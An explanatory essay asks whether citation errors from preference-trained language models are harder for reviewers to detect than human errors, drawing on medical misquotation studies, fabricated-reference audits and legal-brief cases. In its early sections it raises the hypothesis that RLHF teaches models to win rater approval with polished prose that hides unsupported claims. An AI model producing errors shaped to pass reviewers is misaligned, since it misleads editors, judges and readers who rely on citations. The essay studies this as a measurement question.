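# Are errors from preference-trained language models harder to detect than ordinary human citation errors?

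## What is being compared

Writers cite sources so that readers can trace a claim to its evidence, but they often get the citation wrong. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, found some error in about one quotation in six in medical journals. People now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft research papers and court filings, and these drafts contain wrong citations too. Developers train the models partly on human approval of their answers. Some researchers argue that this training makes errors rarer but harder for a reviewer to notice. Here, a reviewer is anyone who judges a text and may reject it, such as a peer reviewer, an editor, a judge, an opposing lawyer or a person paid to rate a model's answers.

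In an invented example, a paper on shift work contains the sentence "Nurses who work nights have more strokes than nurses who work days" and cites a real study. That study followed nurses and measured their blood pressure, but did not count strokes. The author might have written the sentence from memory of an abstract read two years earlier. Or the author might have asked a language model for a paragraph on the health effects of night work, and the model produced the same sentence with the same reference.

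The sentence is equally wrong in both drafts, and in both someone has to open the study and look for the strokes. Asking whether the model is "worse" than the author therefore mixes up how often each writes such a sentence with how often a reviewer notices it. Evidence about one rate is little help in estimating the other. A model could make half as many errors as the author, yet reviewers could miss a larger share of them because its prose is so orderly.

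### Kinds of citation error and the check each needs

Medical researchers who study citations distinguish bibliographic errors from quotation errors. A bibliographic error is a mistake in the details that identify a source, such as a misspelled author name or a wrong page number. A quotation error is a claim that the cited source does not support, whether the writer quotes the source or paraphrases it. The sentence about nurses is a quotation error, even if its reference is correct.

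Quotation errors can be major or minor. In *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, Mogull (2017) counts an error as major if the source does not support the claim, is unrelated to it, or contradicts it. One paper in his review cited an article as evidence that alcohol raises the risk of esophageal cancer, but the article was about treatment and did not mention causes. A minor error leaves the meaning roughly intact. In the standard example, from De Lacey and colleagues' 1985 check of medical journals, an author wrote "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

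The line between the grades is not sharp. Mogull gives the example of a paper that reported no link between blood retinol and cancer but cited a study of breast cancer only. He classifies the error as minor, but a reader interested in another cancer might disagree. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, note that in the one study that measured agreement separately for each grade, raters scored only 0.26 on minor errors (0 is chance, 1 is full agreement). Many researchers also count secondary quotations as errors. In a secondary quotation, an author cites a review article for a finding from the original paper. Mogull treats these separately because the claim itself may match the evidence.

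A fabricated reference points to a work that does not exist, though parts of the reference may be real. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, describes "chimeric" references, which combine parts of real publications into one that nobody published. Some researchers use "hallucination" much more broadly. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for reference checkers, counts a wrong publication year as a hallucination, although people made that mistake long before language models existed. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, coded 225 author-list errors, found in computing-education papers, that an existing scheme would label hallucinated. By far the most common was a missing co-author. A count of "hallucinated references" can therefore include many ordinary mistakes.

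Lawyers cite court decisions instead of studies, but their citation errors can be sorted in a similar way. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) derived five kinds of error from American court filings. Two legal terms are needed to describe them. A reporter citation, such as "15 F.3d 1338", gives the volume, series and first page of a printed decision. A holding is the point of law that the court decided.

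| Kind in law | Example | Nearest kind in science | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | A litigant cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)"; there is no such case | Fabricated reference | Database lookup |
| Mismatched case name | A lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | Chimeric reference, or a bibliographic error if the intended work is clear | Database lookup, then comparison of every detail |
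| Wrong page | Page 511 of a decision in place of page 514 | Bibliographic error | Opening the source in its official page layout |
| Altered quotation | A filing quoted *Chambers v. NASCO* in words the decision does not contain | Quotation error, minor if the meaning survives | Searching the source for the exact words |
| Misrepresented holding | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule on defamation that the decision does not state | Quotation error, usually major | Reading the source |

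The comparison is inexact in places. In science, for example, a page number mostly helps readers find the article, so checking a database record will reveal a wrong one. In law, it points to a passage inside a long decision, so the checker needs to see that page.

Journals already ask authors for both kinds of check. The *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) tell authors to verify bibliographic details against PubMed, a database of medical literature, or against the original. They also hold authors responsible for being able to attest that each reference supports its statement, which a database record cannot show.

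Looking up a citation takes little effort. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a guide for university teachers, begins with checking whether the work exists, which means seeing whether its identifier resolves and whether any index lists the title. The checker then compares the cited authors and venue with the record. According to the guide, the existence check alone should catch most outright fabrications.

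Looking up a reference can still mislead in both directions. İlter found two chimeric references that carried the correct identifier of the work they distorted. One cited a real paper called "Self-Refine" with an invented list of authors and a lengthened title, so a reader who followed the identifier would find a genuine paper and might check no further. A failed lookup, in turn, doesn't prove fabrication. İlter had earlier reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. When he checked the authors' source files, he found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Much of the earlier figure came from software that had garbled genuine identifiers while reading PDF files. Denny and colleagues avoided this mistake by treating 239 references without a title match only as possible fabrications. They called a reference fabricated only if repeated searches by hand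 failed and the entry contained details they could show to be false, such as an impossible page range.

Looking up the cited work doesn't reveal a quotation error, because the work exists and its details are right. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sort misrepresentations of real papers into nine categories. Some, like a changed percentage or a reversed finding, take little understanding to spot once the claim is compared with the relevant passage. Others take judgement, such as when a writer stretches a result about Twitter to all social media. Fetching the paper and finding the passage takes the most effort, and even a changed percentage can't be checked without it.

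How hard an error is to detect also depends on which sources the checker can access. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and ran an automated checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5. The checker caught 84.0% of the misrepresented holdings but only 18.2% of the wrong page numbers. Wrong page numbers are not subtle errors, but free legal databases lack the official page numbers, which require a commercial subscription. Any claim that one writer's errors are "harder to detect" has to specify the reviewer, the time allowed and the sources available.

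### How preference training works

A language model begins as a program that continues text. Given a question, it may add more questions. Developers first train it on examples of good answers until it responds with an answer. Preference training usually comes next, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the classic method, which OpenAI established in 2022 with its InstructGPT model.

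It starts with people comparing outputs. A rater sees a prompt with two or more answers and marks which is better.

Next, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, connect this step to a standard statistical model of choice, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, in which only the gap between two scores matters:

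probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance of either being chosen is 50%, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choices fit the recorded ones as well as possible.

Finally, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, because otherwise it can learn to produce odd text that the reward model overrates. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for this last stage. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly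 on the recorded comparisons, but they still train it toward what people preferred.

Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective". In the case of the nurses, the reward model learns from a rater's preference for the paragraph whether or not the rater has opened the study.

Human approval is only one influence on a current model. Developers also train on tasks that a program can grade, such as maths problems with known answers or code that must pass a test, and Lambert describes RLHF as now "just one piece" of the later stages of training. Tülu 3, a 2024 model with a fully published recipe, was trained on about a million example answers and a million preference pairs, then on some 10,000 prompts with automatically checkable results. Several developers in 2026 train separate specialist models and then merge their skills into one. The preferences themselves often come from other AI models,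 and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, traces this shift away from human labels.

This mixture makes it hard to tell what caused an error. If a chatbot in 2026 produces the sentence about strokes, the error could come from preference training, another stage, or gaps in what the model initially learned. A researcher could attribute it to preference training only by comparing versions of one model that differ in that training and little else.

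### Errors made and errors left after review

The two questions about the nurses join in a simple product:

undetected errors = errors made × miss rate

The miss rate is the share of existing errors that reviewers miss, and the formula assumes that someone corrects every error they notice. In a hypothetical example, if an author makes 20 errors in 100 citations and reviewers miss 70% of them, 14 remain. If a model makes 10 errors in 100 citations and reviewers miss 90% of them, 9 remain. The model's errors are harder to detect, but fewer of them remain after review.

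Even if reviewers missed all 10 of the model's errors, that result would not reverse, because at most 10 errors would remain. But if reviewers miss only 20% of the author's 20 errors, 4 remain in the author's text and 9 in the model's, even though the model made half as many to begin with. How much a hidden error matters therefore depends heavily on how well reviewers catch ordinary ones.

The product also has to be calculated separately for each kind of error. A draft might contain 10 fabricated references, of which reviewers miss 1, and 10 quotation errors, of which they miss 8, for an overall miss rate of 45%. If a newer model stops fabricating references and changes nothing else, the overall miss rate rises to 80%, even though no individual error has become harder to spot and the number missed has fallen from 9 to 8. A higher average miss rate is therefore weak evidence that the surrounding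 text conceals errors.

Most published error rates do not measure the same side of this formula. The studies that Baethge and Jergas pooled mainly examined peer-reviewed research articles, so their one-in-six figure describes errors left after authors, reviewers and editors had finished. Nobody recorded how many there were before. If 17 quotations in 100 are wrong in print and review missed 85% of the errors, authors originally made 20. If review missed half, they made 34. (Review can add errors as well. Baethge and Jergas mention references that authors fail to update when they revise a manuscript.)

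Research on models mostly examines their unedited output. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave 92 drafting prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 case citations in the responses, before any lawyer could remove one. İlter observes that most early studies of fabricated references likewise examined what a model produces on request, and few looked at published work. Comparing a figure from such studies with the journal figure means comparing a first draft with a finished article.

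The figures also cover different errors. Jergas and Baethge's earlier review of journals excluded references too faulty to trace, so it cannot show how often people cite works that do not exist. The ChatGPT experiment counted only non-existent cases and mismatched names, not real cases cited for claims they do not support. The sentence about the nurses would have counted as an error in the journal review but not in the ChatGPT experiment.

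## Misquotation in scientific journals

Nearly all researchers who measure misquotation choose some journals in their own specialty, draw references at random from the published articles, fetch the cited papers and compare each one with the sentence that cites it. This is slow, so most of the studies are small. In a 2025 meta-analysis, Baethge and Jergas statistically pooled the results of 46 such studies, with a median of 235 citations checked in each.

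Together the studies cover 32,074 quotations from 14 countries and 22 medical fields, published between 1984 and 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, so people made practically all of the errors in these quotations. Baethge and Jergas suspect that their estimate may be among the last based almost entirely on human errors.

### The pooled estimate

They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). Major errors account for 8.0% of quotations (6.4% to 10.0%) and minor errors for 7.8% (5.7% to 10.5%). These add up to less than the total, partly because only 36 of the studies graded the errors they found. The total also includes secondary quotations, which came to 5.3% in the 18 studies that reported them.

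The confidence interval applies to the average, and individual studies are often far from that average. For a new study of the same type, Baethge and Jergas give a 95% prediction interval of 5% to 46%. Their I² statistic, the share of the variation between studies that sampling chance cannot explain, is 98%. They advise readers not to rely on the exact figure, but note that most of the studies found more than 10%. When they adjusted for unpublished studies that might have distorted the result, the estimate rose slightly, to 18.7%.

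Recent articles contained about as many errors as articles from the 1980s, and the fitted trend was flat (p = 0.85). The interval around that trend is wide, however, ranging from a fall in the error rate from 20% to roughly 10% over thirty years to a rise to about 30%. There may have been an improvement too small to detect with 46 very uneven studies.

### Errors per reference and errors per quotation

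In 2015, the same two researchers had put the total at 25.4%. Two years later, Mogull used many of the same studies and arrived at 14.5%. Most of the difference comes from using different denominators.

Suppose an article has 10 references and cites seven of them once and three of them three times. That makes 16 citing sentences, and 4 of them are wrong. The error rate is 40% if the errors are divided by the number of references, and 25% if they are divided by the number of citing sentences. Only the 25% figure measures how likely a given cited statement is to be wrong, which is what a reader would normally want to know. The 40% figure isn't a true percentage, because an article with enough repeat citations could have more errors than references, which would put its rate above 100%.

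Most researchers in this field nevertheless divided by references. Four of the studies in Mogull's review recorded both numbers, so the effect is easy to see:

| Journals (year of sample) | References | Quotations | Errors | Errors per 100 references | Errors per 100 quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy (2001) | 199 | 272 | 52 | 26.1 | 19.1 |
| Dermatology (1992) | 240 | 392 | 70 | 29.2 | 17.9 |
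| Orthopaedics (2007–8) | 200 | 398 | 136 | 68.0 | 34.2 |
| Orthopaedics (2009) | 249 | 408 | 73 | 29.3 | 17.9 |

Counting by quotations instead of references can even change how journals rank. The anatomy journals did slightly better than the dermatology journals when counted by references, but slightly worse when counted by quotations.

Mogull had to estimate the number of quotations for ten of his 15 studies, using the average from the four studies above, 1.66 quotations per reference. His 804 errors come to 24.1 per 100 references but 14.5 per 100 quotations. Baethge and Jergas did much the same in 2025 for 22 of their 46 studies, with an average of 1.56. When they recalculated the 28 studies from their 2015 review this way, the error rate dropped from 25.4% to 17.0%. So the change in calculation accounts for almost all of the apparent fall between their two reviews, and the two figures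 are not evidence that citation has become more accurate.

However, the correction may lower the error rate too much. It assumes that the checkers looked at every sentence citing a chosen reference, but at least one team in Mogull's review reported only the first such sentence. The enlarged denominator then includes sentences that nobody graded, which makes the rate too low. Four other teams reported only the worst error for each reference. If those teams read every sentence, this can only lower the error count, although Mogull thinks it makes his figure slightly too high. It does inflate the share of major errors.

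Baethge and Jergas's own subgroups also suggest an overcorrection. The 22 studies with an estimated denominator averaged 12.7%, and the other 24 averaged 21.5%. Undoing the estimate (12.7% × 1.56) gives about 20%, close to the average of the other 24. One would expect this if many of the 22 teams had graded a single sentence per reference, although the two groups may also differ in other ways. The true rate per quotation could well be closer to one in five than to one in six.

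Estimates of severity also differ. Mogull classed 65% of the errors as major, whereas Baethge and Jergas's figures imply about half. This is partly because Mogull excluded secondary quotations from the error count wherever he could. About half of the original studies had counted them as minor errors, so excluding them lowers the total and raises the share of major errors.

### What checkers count as an error

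Two careful people can read the same sentence and the same source and still disagree about whether one supports the other. Researchers measure this with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two checkers would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Only seven of the 46 studies reported kappa, which measures how much checkers agree beyond chance. The average was 0.73, with a range from 0.61 to 0.96. By the usual rule of thumb that is good agreement, but it still leaves a fair amount of room for disagreement. Suppose two checkers each mark 17 quotations in 100 as wrong. If they marked them at random, they would agree on about 72 of the 100. A kappa of 0.73 means that they agree on about 92. Both reject the same 13 quotations, both accept 79, and each rejects 4 that the other accepts. The error rate is 13% if both checkers must reject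 a quotation for it to count as an error, and 21% if one rejection is enough. The checkers in the studies were mostly specialists with the source open in front of them, and in many of the studies they settled disagreements by discussion.

The definition of an error can change the rate more than individual judgement does. Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, checked 250 random citations, 50 from each of five prestigious journals including *Nature* and *Science*, and reported an error rate of 25%. According to Times Higher Education, the two researchers judged about half of the faulty citations (12.9% of all those checked) "impossible to substantiate". In some of these, a paper's methods section was a single sentence attributing its methods to another paper, and readers could not tell from either paper whether anything important had been changed.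 Another 8.5% of citations had no support in the source, and 3.6% had only partial support. A stricter definition of misquotation that included only these last two groups would lower the rate to 12.1%.

Cumberledge, Smith and their colleague Benjamin Riley later examined five leading history journals and found that 24.27% of citations did not support the statement they were cited for, according to The College Fix's *Nearly 1 in 4 history journal citations are inaccurate*. This finding gives little support to Jergas and Baethge's 2015 speculation that footnotes, which are common in the humanities, might make it harder to get away with a misleading citation.

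Another way to check whether a citation is accurate is to ask the person who wrote the cited paper. In *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025) sent authors a real passage that cited one of their papers and asked for their views on the citation. Of the 2,648 who replied, 16.6% disagreed that the citation was appropriate, which Wakeling and colleagues treat as the error rate. In response to other questions about the same passages, 8.1% said their paper was unrelated to the statement or contradicted it, while 37.6% chose something short of "fully supports". The error rate is therefore about 8%, 17% or 38%, depending on how much support a citation needs.

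The lower two figures are very close to Baethge and Jergas's rates for major errors and for all errors, though probably partly by luck. Wakeling and colleagues emailed almost 128,000 authors and heard from about 2% of them, apparently because many invitations ended up in spam filters.

Pavlovic, Weissgerber and colleagues (2020), in *How accurate are citations of frequently cited papers in biomedical literature?*, also consulted the original authors, but at a later stage. They collected 7,438 citations of 27 heavily cited papers from the University of Belgrade and the Mayo Clinic. According to Wakeling and colleagues, three members of the team screened the citations and consulted the first author of the cited paper when they suspected an error. The error rate was 9.2%. Authors could clear a suspect citation but had little chance to object to one that the screeners had passed, which may be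 one reason the rate is low. The rate again depends on whether citations or articles are counted, since 11% of the citing articles in the Belgrade sample and 15% of those in the Mayo sample contained at least one inaccurate citation.

Wakeling and colleagues found no significant difference between disciplines, and they suggest that earlier results varied widely mostly because some checkers were stricter than others. Mogull has some evidence against that explanation. Two teams studied orthopaedic journals a year or two apart and found overall error rates of 34.2% and 17.9%, but their results nearly matched for the journals both had sampled. They found errors in 22.8% and 20.0% of quotations in the American edition of the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, and in 15.8% and 16.2% in the British edition. This suggests that the overall rates differed more because of the journals sampled than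 because of the checkers. Wakeling and colleagues' finding about disciplines can still hold, since a broad discipline contains good and bad journals, and they had fewer than 100 respondents in engineering.

Their article also contains a borderline case. They credit Mogull with pointing out that some researchers count "articles found to have at least one citation error". Mogull objected to dividing the number of errors by the number of references. The paraphrase is roughly right if "articles" means the cited articles, but wrong if it means the citing articles, as many readers would assume. One checker might call this a minor error and another might let it pass.

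### How misquotations arise and spread

A wrong sentence looks the same whether its author relied on memory, skimmed an abstract or copied the claim from someone else. Researchers therefore learn about causes from patterns in the errors and from what authors report.

Pavlovic and colleagues found that the most common error was citing a paper for a finding it does not contain, which made up 38.4% of the inaccurate citations. Misinterpretations of findings that the paper did contain made up another 15.4%. The most common error is consistent with authors not reading the papers they cite. One of Wakeling and colleagues' respondents believed that the citing authors had picked the paper only because its title contained "transporter". Others complained of authors who cite from the abstract or copy references from other articles.

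Authors who have read a paper can still overstate its findings. One respondent had reported a strong correlation, which the citing article described as causation. Another had reported that immune cells called macrophages clear debris only in young settings, and the citing article left out the age. About a quarter of the respondents thought the citation oversimplified their work, but 44% of those still considered it appropriate.

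Jergas and Baethge add some less obvious causes. Authors may read into a paper what they hope to find, or cite it to credit a colleague or satisfy a reviewer. Sometimes the original paper presents its results misleadingly, and a hasty reader repeats the misleading claim.

Errors spread when authors copy citations from one another. Simkin and Roychowdhury, whose work Jergas and Baethge describe, tracked misprints in physics citations. If many reference lists repeat the same wrong page number, the later authors probably copied the entry. Using a model of how misprints multiply, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that authors copy 70% to 90% of their citations from other papers' lists without reading the original. Jergas and Baethge caution that someone can read a paper and still copy its details from elsewhere. Pavlovic and colleagues looked at content instead of misprints, and about a fifth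 of the inaccurate citations in their samples appeared to repeat mistakes from earlier papers. Errors were also more likely in review articles and when the cited paper was older.

Stang and colleagues examined citations of a commentary that criticised the Newcastle–Ottawa scale, a tool for judging the quality of observational studies. According to Wakeling and colleagues, 98% of the indirect quotations presented the commentary as support for using the scale. This is an extreme case. Baethge and Jergas excluded studies of a single paper from their analysis because researchers tend to choose papers they already know to be misquoted.

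The best-known chain of copied errors concerns spinach. In 1981 Hamblin wrote, without giving a source, that spinach was reputed to be rich in iron because of a misplaced decimal point in an old measurement. Larsson repeated the story in the *Journal of Internal Medicine* in 1995, citing Hamblin. Lusk's *Popeye was wrong. Or was he right?* reproduces the passage. Many other authors also repeated the story. According to the essayist Gwern, Sutton looked for its origin in 2010 and found no misplaced decimal point behind the belief, and Hamblin agreed that he had probably taken the story from *Reader's Digest*. Gwern adds that Ole Bjørn Rekdal then discovered that the magazine had printed it eight years after Hamblin's article. The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), a blog on academic publishing, describes Rekdal's paper, "Academic Urban Legends", as an account of one myth inside another.

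Larsson's sentence would probably have passed a quotation check, since Hamblin did tell the story. At most, a checker would have marked it as a secondary quotation. The studies that Baethge and Jergas pooled compare a statement with the source it names, so a false claim copied accurately from one paper to the next does not add to the 16.9%.

### Errors that passed review

Most of these misquotations survived peer review, so reviewers and editors evidently often miss ordinary human errors, including major ones. The errors aren't all subtle, since in Baethge and Jergas's experience, checking a quotation is often straightforward once someone has the source.

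Smith and Cumberledge told Times Higher Education that checking 500 citations had taken them two months, partly because few references give page numbers. One was to an old 1,000-page medical textbook. The articles they sampled from had about 53 references each, so at that pace a full check of one article would take around six days. Few unpaid reviewers will do this, and Wakeling and colleagues' respondents disagreed about whether it was reasonable to ask them to.

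Reviewers also have less reason to check the citations where errors are more common. Of Wakeling and colleagues' respondents, 83% found a citation appropriate when it concerned the central point of the cited paper, but only 39% did when it concerned a background element. Authors often use background citations to introduce a topic, and a reviewer concentrating on the methods and results may pass over them. Not all the errors are harmless. In an earlier study of psychiatric papers, Baethge rated 21% of the wrong quotations as highly important to the message of the citing article and only 5% as negligible.

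More selective journals have only slightly lower error rates. Baethge and Jergas found a weak negative correlation (−0.25) between a journal's error rate and its impact factor, which measures how often other articles cite it. This is little evidence that reviewers at high-impact journals catch more errors, because those journals may attract more careful authors.

Few citation errors are corrected after publication either. In Wakeling and colleagues' survey, 46% of authors had seen an inappropriate citation of their work and done nothing. Only 11% had ever acted, usually by writing to the citing authors, and several who had asked for a correction reported no success. Authors have little incentive to complain, since even a wrong citation adds to their citation count.

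Fabricated references are still far rarer in print than misquotations. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes a recent audit of biomedical papers that found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one researcher says that inaccurate AI-generated citations are a bigger problem than fabricated ones.

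None of this gives a detection rate, because nobody counted the errors that reviewers caught. To measure one on real submissions, someone would have to check the quotations in manuscripts when they arrive at a journal and again after publication. Other researchers have instead planted known errors in manuscripts and counted how many of them the reviewers reported.

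## Citation errors in legal briefs written by people

Journals usually keep submitted manuscripts confidential, so outsiders can rarely count the errors that reviewers catch. Courts put most filings on the public record, so anyone can read a party's brief (its written argument to the court), the opponent's response and the judge's decision. A researcher could check the quotations in a sample of old briefs and see which errors the opponent or the judge pointed out.

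Apparently nobody has done this for briefs written before language models, and there seems to be no legal counterpart to the 46 studies that Baethge and Jergas pooled. Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden 'AI Tax' May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025) reports that judges have long had to deal with misquoted and misrepresented cases. Most of the counting, however, concerns AI. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that one public tracker lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. The evidence on human errors is mainly one company's study of its own product, some errors that AI researchers found by accident, and a few that somebody traced by hand.

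### Judicata's grades for large law firms

In 2018 the legal research start-up Judicata used Clerk, its new brief-grading software, to check nearly 500 briefs filed in California courts by the 20 largest law firms in the state. Judicata's chief executive, Itai Gurari, reported the results in *Judging Lawyers*, an article on the legal research site LLRX. Nearly every brief contained misspelled case names, wrong page numbers and misquoted cases or statutes. Eight of the 20 firms had misspelled the judge's name.

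Judicata's Clerk software compares quotations in a brief with the cited opinions and notes where they differ, according to ABA Journal's *Judicata automated review scores brief's lines of attack*. This can reveal an altered quotation, but not a paraphrase that misstates what the court decided.

Gurari gives no error rate per quotation, and "nearly every brief" could contain an error at very different rates. In a brief with 50 quotations, the chance of at least one error is 92% if one quotation in 20 is wrong, and nearly 100% if one in six is wrong, as in medical journals.

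The count also depends on what the software treats as a misquotation. *CLERC* (2024), which presents a dataset of American court opinions, searched for the opinions' direct quotations in the cases they came from and found exact matches for only 16%. At least a quarter of the quotations contained changes that the judges had marked with square brackets. Others differed in punctuation, and a few in wording. One opinion had "punishable for a term of imprisonment exceeding one year" where the source had "punishable by imprisonment for more than one year". A program that called every failed match a misquotation would put the error rate at 84%, which is far too high. Clerk's rules are presumably looser, but Gurari doesn't explain them, or how Judicata decided that about a third of the misquotations looked intentional.

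Judicata was selling Clerk by subscription at the time, and Gurari attributed the errors to a lack of proofreading tools made for lawyers. The company later examined two large firms' briefs in one California Supreme Court case. Carolyn Elefant, writing for Above the Law, reports that Judicata found numerous citation errors, altered quotations and a case that court rules no longer allowed anyone to cite. Such errors are quite plausibly common even in expensive briefs, but Judicata's figures can't establish how common.

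### Slips in appellate briefs from before 2022

Liu and colleagues found human errors while testing their automated citation checker. The excerpts in which they planted errors came from briefs that lawyers had filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021. The checker then flagged some citations that the researchers had not touched. When they looked these up, they found 17 clear mistakes by the original lawyers:

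| Slip | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled case name | 7 | "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe* |
| Wrong volume | 3 | "216 F.3d 659" for 276 F.3d 659 |
| Wrong page | 2 | Page 67 for page 68 |
| Altered quotation | 5 | "jurisdiction over all" for "jurisdiction of all" |

None of these obviously changes the meaning. In the terms used for journals, they are 12 bibliographic errors and five minor quotation errors.

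Dividing the 17 by the number of citations would not give an error rate, because the researchers looked only at citations the checker had flagged and would not have seen any error it missed. They also searched only for non-existent cases, mismatched names and altered quotations, so a misrepresented holding, the legal counterpart of a major quotation error, would probably have escaped notice. They set aside another 22 passages as debatable, including three citations they could not find but were unwilling to call non-existent.

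People occasionally cited non-existent cases before language models. Liu and colleagues mention a 2009 court document that discusses one. In a later summary of their work, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, they call such citations "exceedingly rare" before generative AI. That is probably right, since a lawyer has little reason to invent a case that anyone can look up, but they give no count.

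Other tests of citation checkers also assume that lawyers cite correctly. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs, altered some, and treated the originals as valid. Fourteen AI configurations rejected between 5% and 52% of the unaltered citations in briefs. Verma counts all these rejections as false alarms, though some may reflect real errors by the lawyers.

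The closest thing to a random audit checked factual claims by judges instead of quotations. In 2017 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, randomly selected 83 Supreme Court majority opinions from 2011 to 2015. Only 24 contained the kind of claims about the outside world that it wanted to check, and its reporters found seven errors in those. They considered the sample far too small to estimate an error rate. Counting the court's own corrections would not help much either, because ProPublica found that the court makes them very quietly. In 2016 the government told the court that a figure in one opinion was badly wrong, and a year later the figure was still there.

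### How two words came to look like a legal standard

Alsbrook (2024), in *Untangling Unreliable Citations*, traces one error through more than twenty years of court documents. The error concerns depositions, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial. Rule 30(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party depose a company by sending it a list of topics. The company then chooses and prepares someone to answer. Those answers usually bind the company, so lawyers fight over the list. The rule requires the questioner to describe the topics with "reasonable particularity".

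In *Prokosch v. Catalina Lighting* (2000), a Minnesota judge rebuked a lamp company that had misled the plaintiff and sent an unprepared witness. The judge also explained the two sides' duties to each other, and used the words "painstaking specificity" to describe the questioner's duty.

In 2006 Judge David Waxse in Kansas heard a request from the telecoms company Sprint to block a deposition. Sprint had not complained about the list of topics, but Waxse discussed it anyway. Citing *Prokosch*, he wrote that "the requesting party must take care to designate, with painstaking specificity", the subjects of the questions.

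Lawyers for other companies then cited the Sprint opinion as if it had set a stricter standard than the rule. Some judges accepted this. Judges in Oregon quoted the sentence in 2015 and 2017, and it appeared in a Westlaw headnote, one of the short summaries lawyers use to search for cases. In 2023 a California judge wrote that many courts in his region had adopted the "painstaking specificity standard" and cited four decisions. Alsbrook read all four. One treated the standard as changed, two used the phrase to describe the ordinary duties under the rule, and one did not concern Rule 30(b)(6).

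Alsbrook puts most of the blame on Waxse, which seems a little harsh. A judge in Iowa noted in 2008 that the same sentence appeared in both earlier opinions, so Waxse had apparently copied it faithfully. A few lines later he referred to "reasonably particularized areas of inquiry", close to the wording of the rule. The mistake was to treat a judge's emphasis as a new requirement, and it is hard to say who made it first.

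This also made the error hard to see. If a lawyer cites the Sprint opinion for the stricter standard, a checker will find that the opinion exists, the page is right, and the quoted words are there and sound like a rule. To discover the error, the checker has to compare those words with the actual rule, or go back another step to *Prokosch* and notice what the judge was arguing about. Each new opinion that repeats the phrase gives the next lawyer another genuine source to cite.

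Repetition can also make a legal claim partly true, whereas repeating the story about the decimal point doesn't change how much iron spinach contains. Once some judges have applied a "painstaking specificity" standard, a lawyer can correctly write that some courts require it.

Several judges noticed the problem. The Iowa judge warned that the phrase "should not be taken too literally". In 2009 a judge in South Dakota went back to *Prokosch* and found no sign that its author had meant to replace the standard in the rule. A 2010 opinion described the stricter standard as "made from whole cloth", but it turned up in California thirteen years later. When a trial judge rejects a bad citation, the ruling settles the matter only in that case, and lawyers elsewhere can go on using the citation. Multiplying the number of errors by the miss rate doesn't capture this, because it assumes that an error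 disappears once someone notices it.

Alsbrook's article itself contains a citation error. Its footnote on the origin of the phrase gives the volume and page of *Prokosch* for another case as well, *Reed v. Nellcor Puritan Bennett*. The error got through even though law reviews are known for the effort their student editors put into checking citations.

### Quotations marked "(cleaned up)"

Legal quotations often contain older quotations, and each writer adds brackets, ellipses and citations. In March 2017 the lawyer Jack Metzler proposed on Twitter that writers remove this clutter and put "(cleaned up)" after the quotation. Under his proposal, they may also drop inner quotation marks and footnote numbers, and change capitalization. A writer who uses the label promises that nothing else has changed.

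Judges adopted the label quickly. Alsbrook counted 58 opinions that used it in 2017, 839 federal opinions in 2018, and more than 4,000 opinions in 2021.

The marks that Metzler wanted to remove also show readers where to check a quotation for changes. In an invented example, a 1995 opinion requires a notice to be "clear, posted at the workplace and timely". A 2010 opinion quotes this as "clear . . . and timely". A lawyer who follows Metzler's proposal can quote the 2010 opinion as "clear and timely (cleaned up)". This breaks no rule, but the reader can no longer see that a condition is missing. A reader who checks the 2010 opinion will see the dots, but must open the 1995 opinion to learn what they replaced.

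The "(cleaned up)" label can hide more when the writer is less careful or less honest. In 2021 a federal appeals court criticised a party for using it on a quotation that left out relevant text. The same year, Justice Clarence Thomas used it in a Supreme Court opinion, *Brownback v. King*. Alsbrook accepts that Thomas's quotation is defensible but argues that it left out important nuances of the earlier case. Neither example shows how often this happens, and nobody seems to have checked a sample of cleaned-up quotations against their sources. California's official style manual requires writers to indicate or explain any departure from the original, according to the legal blog At The Lectern, which asked the state's Supreme Court justices whether the label breaks this rule.

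### Opponents as reviewers

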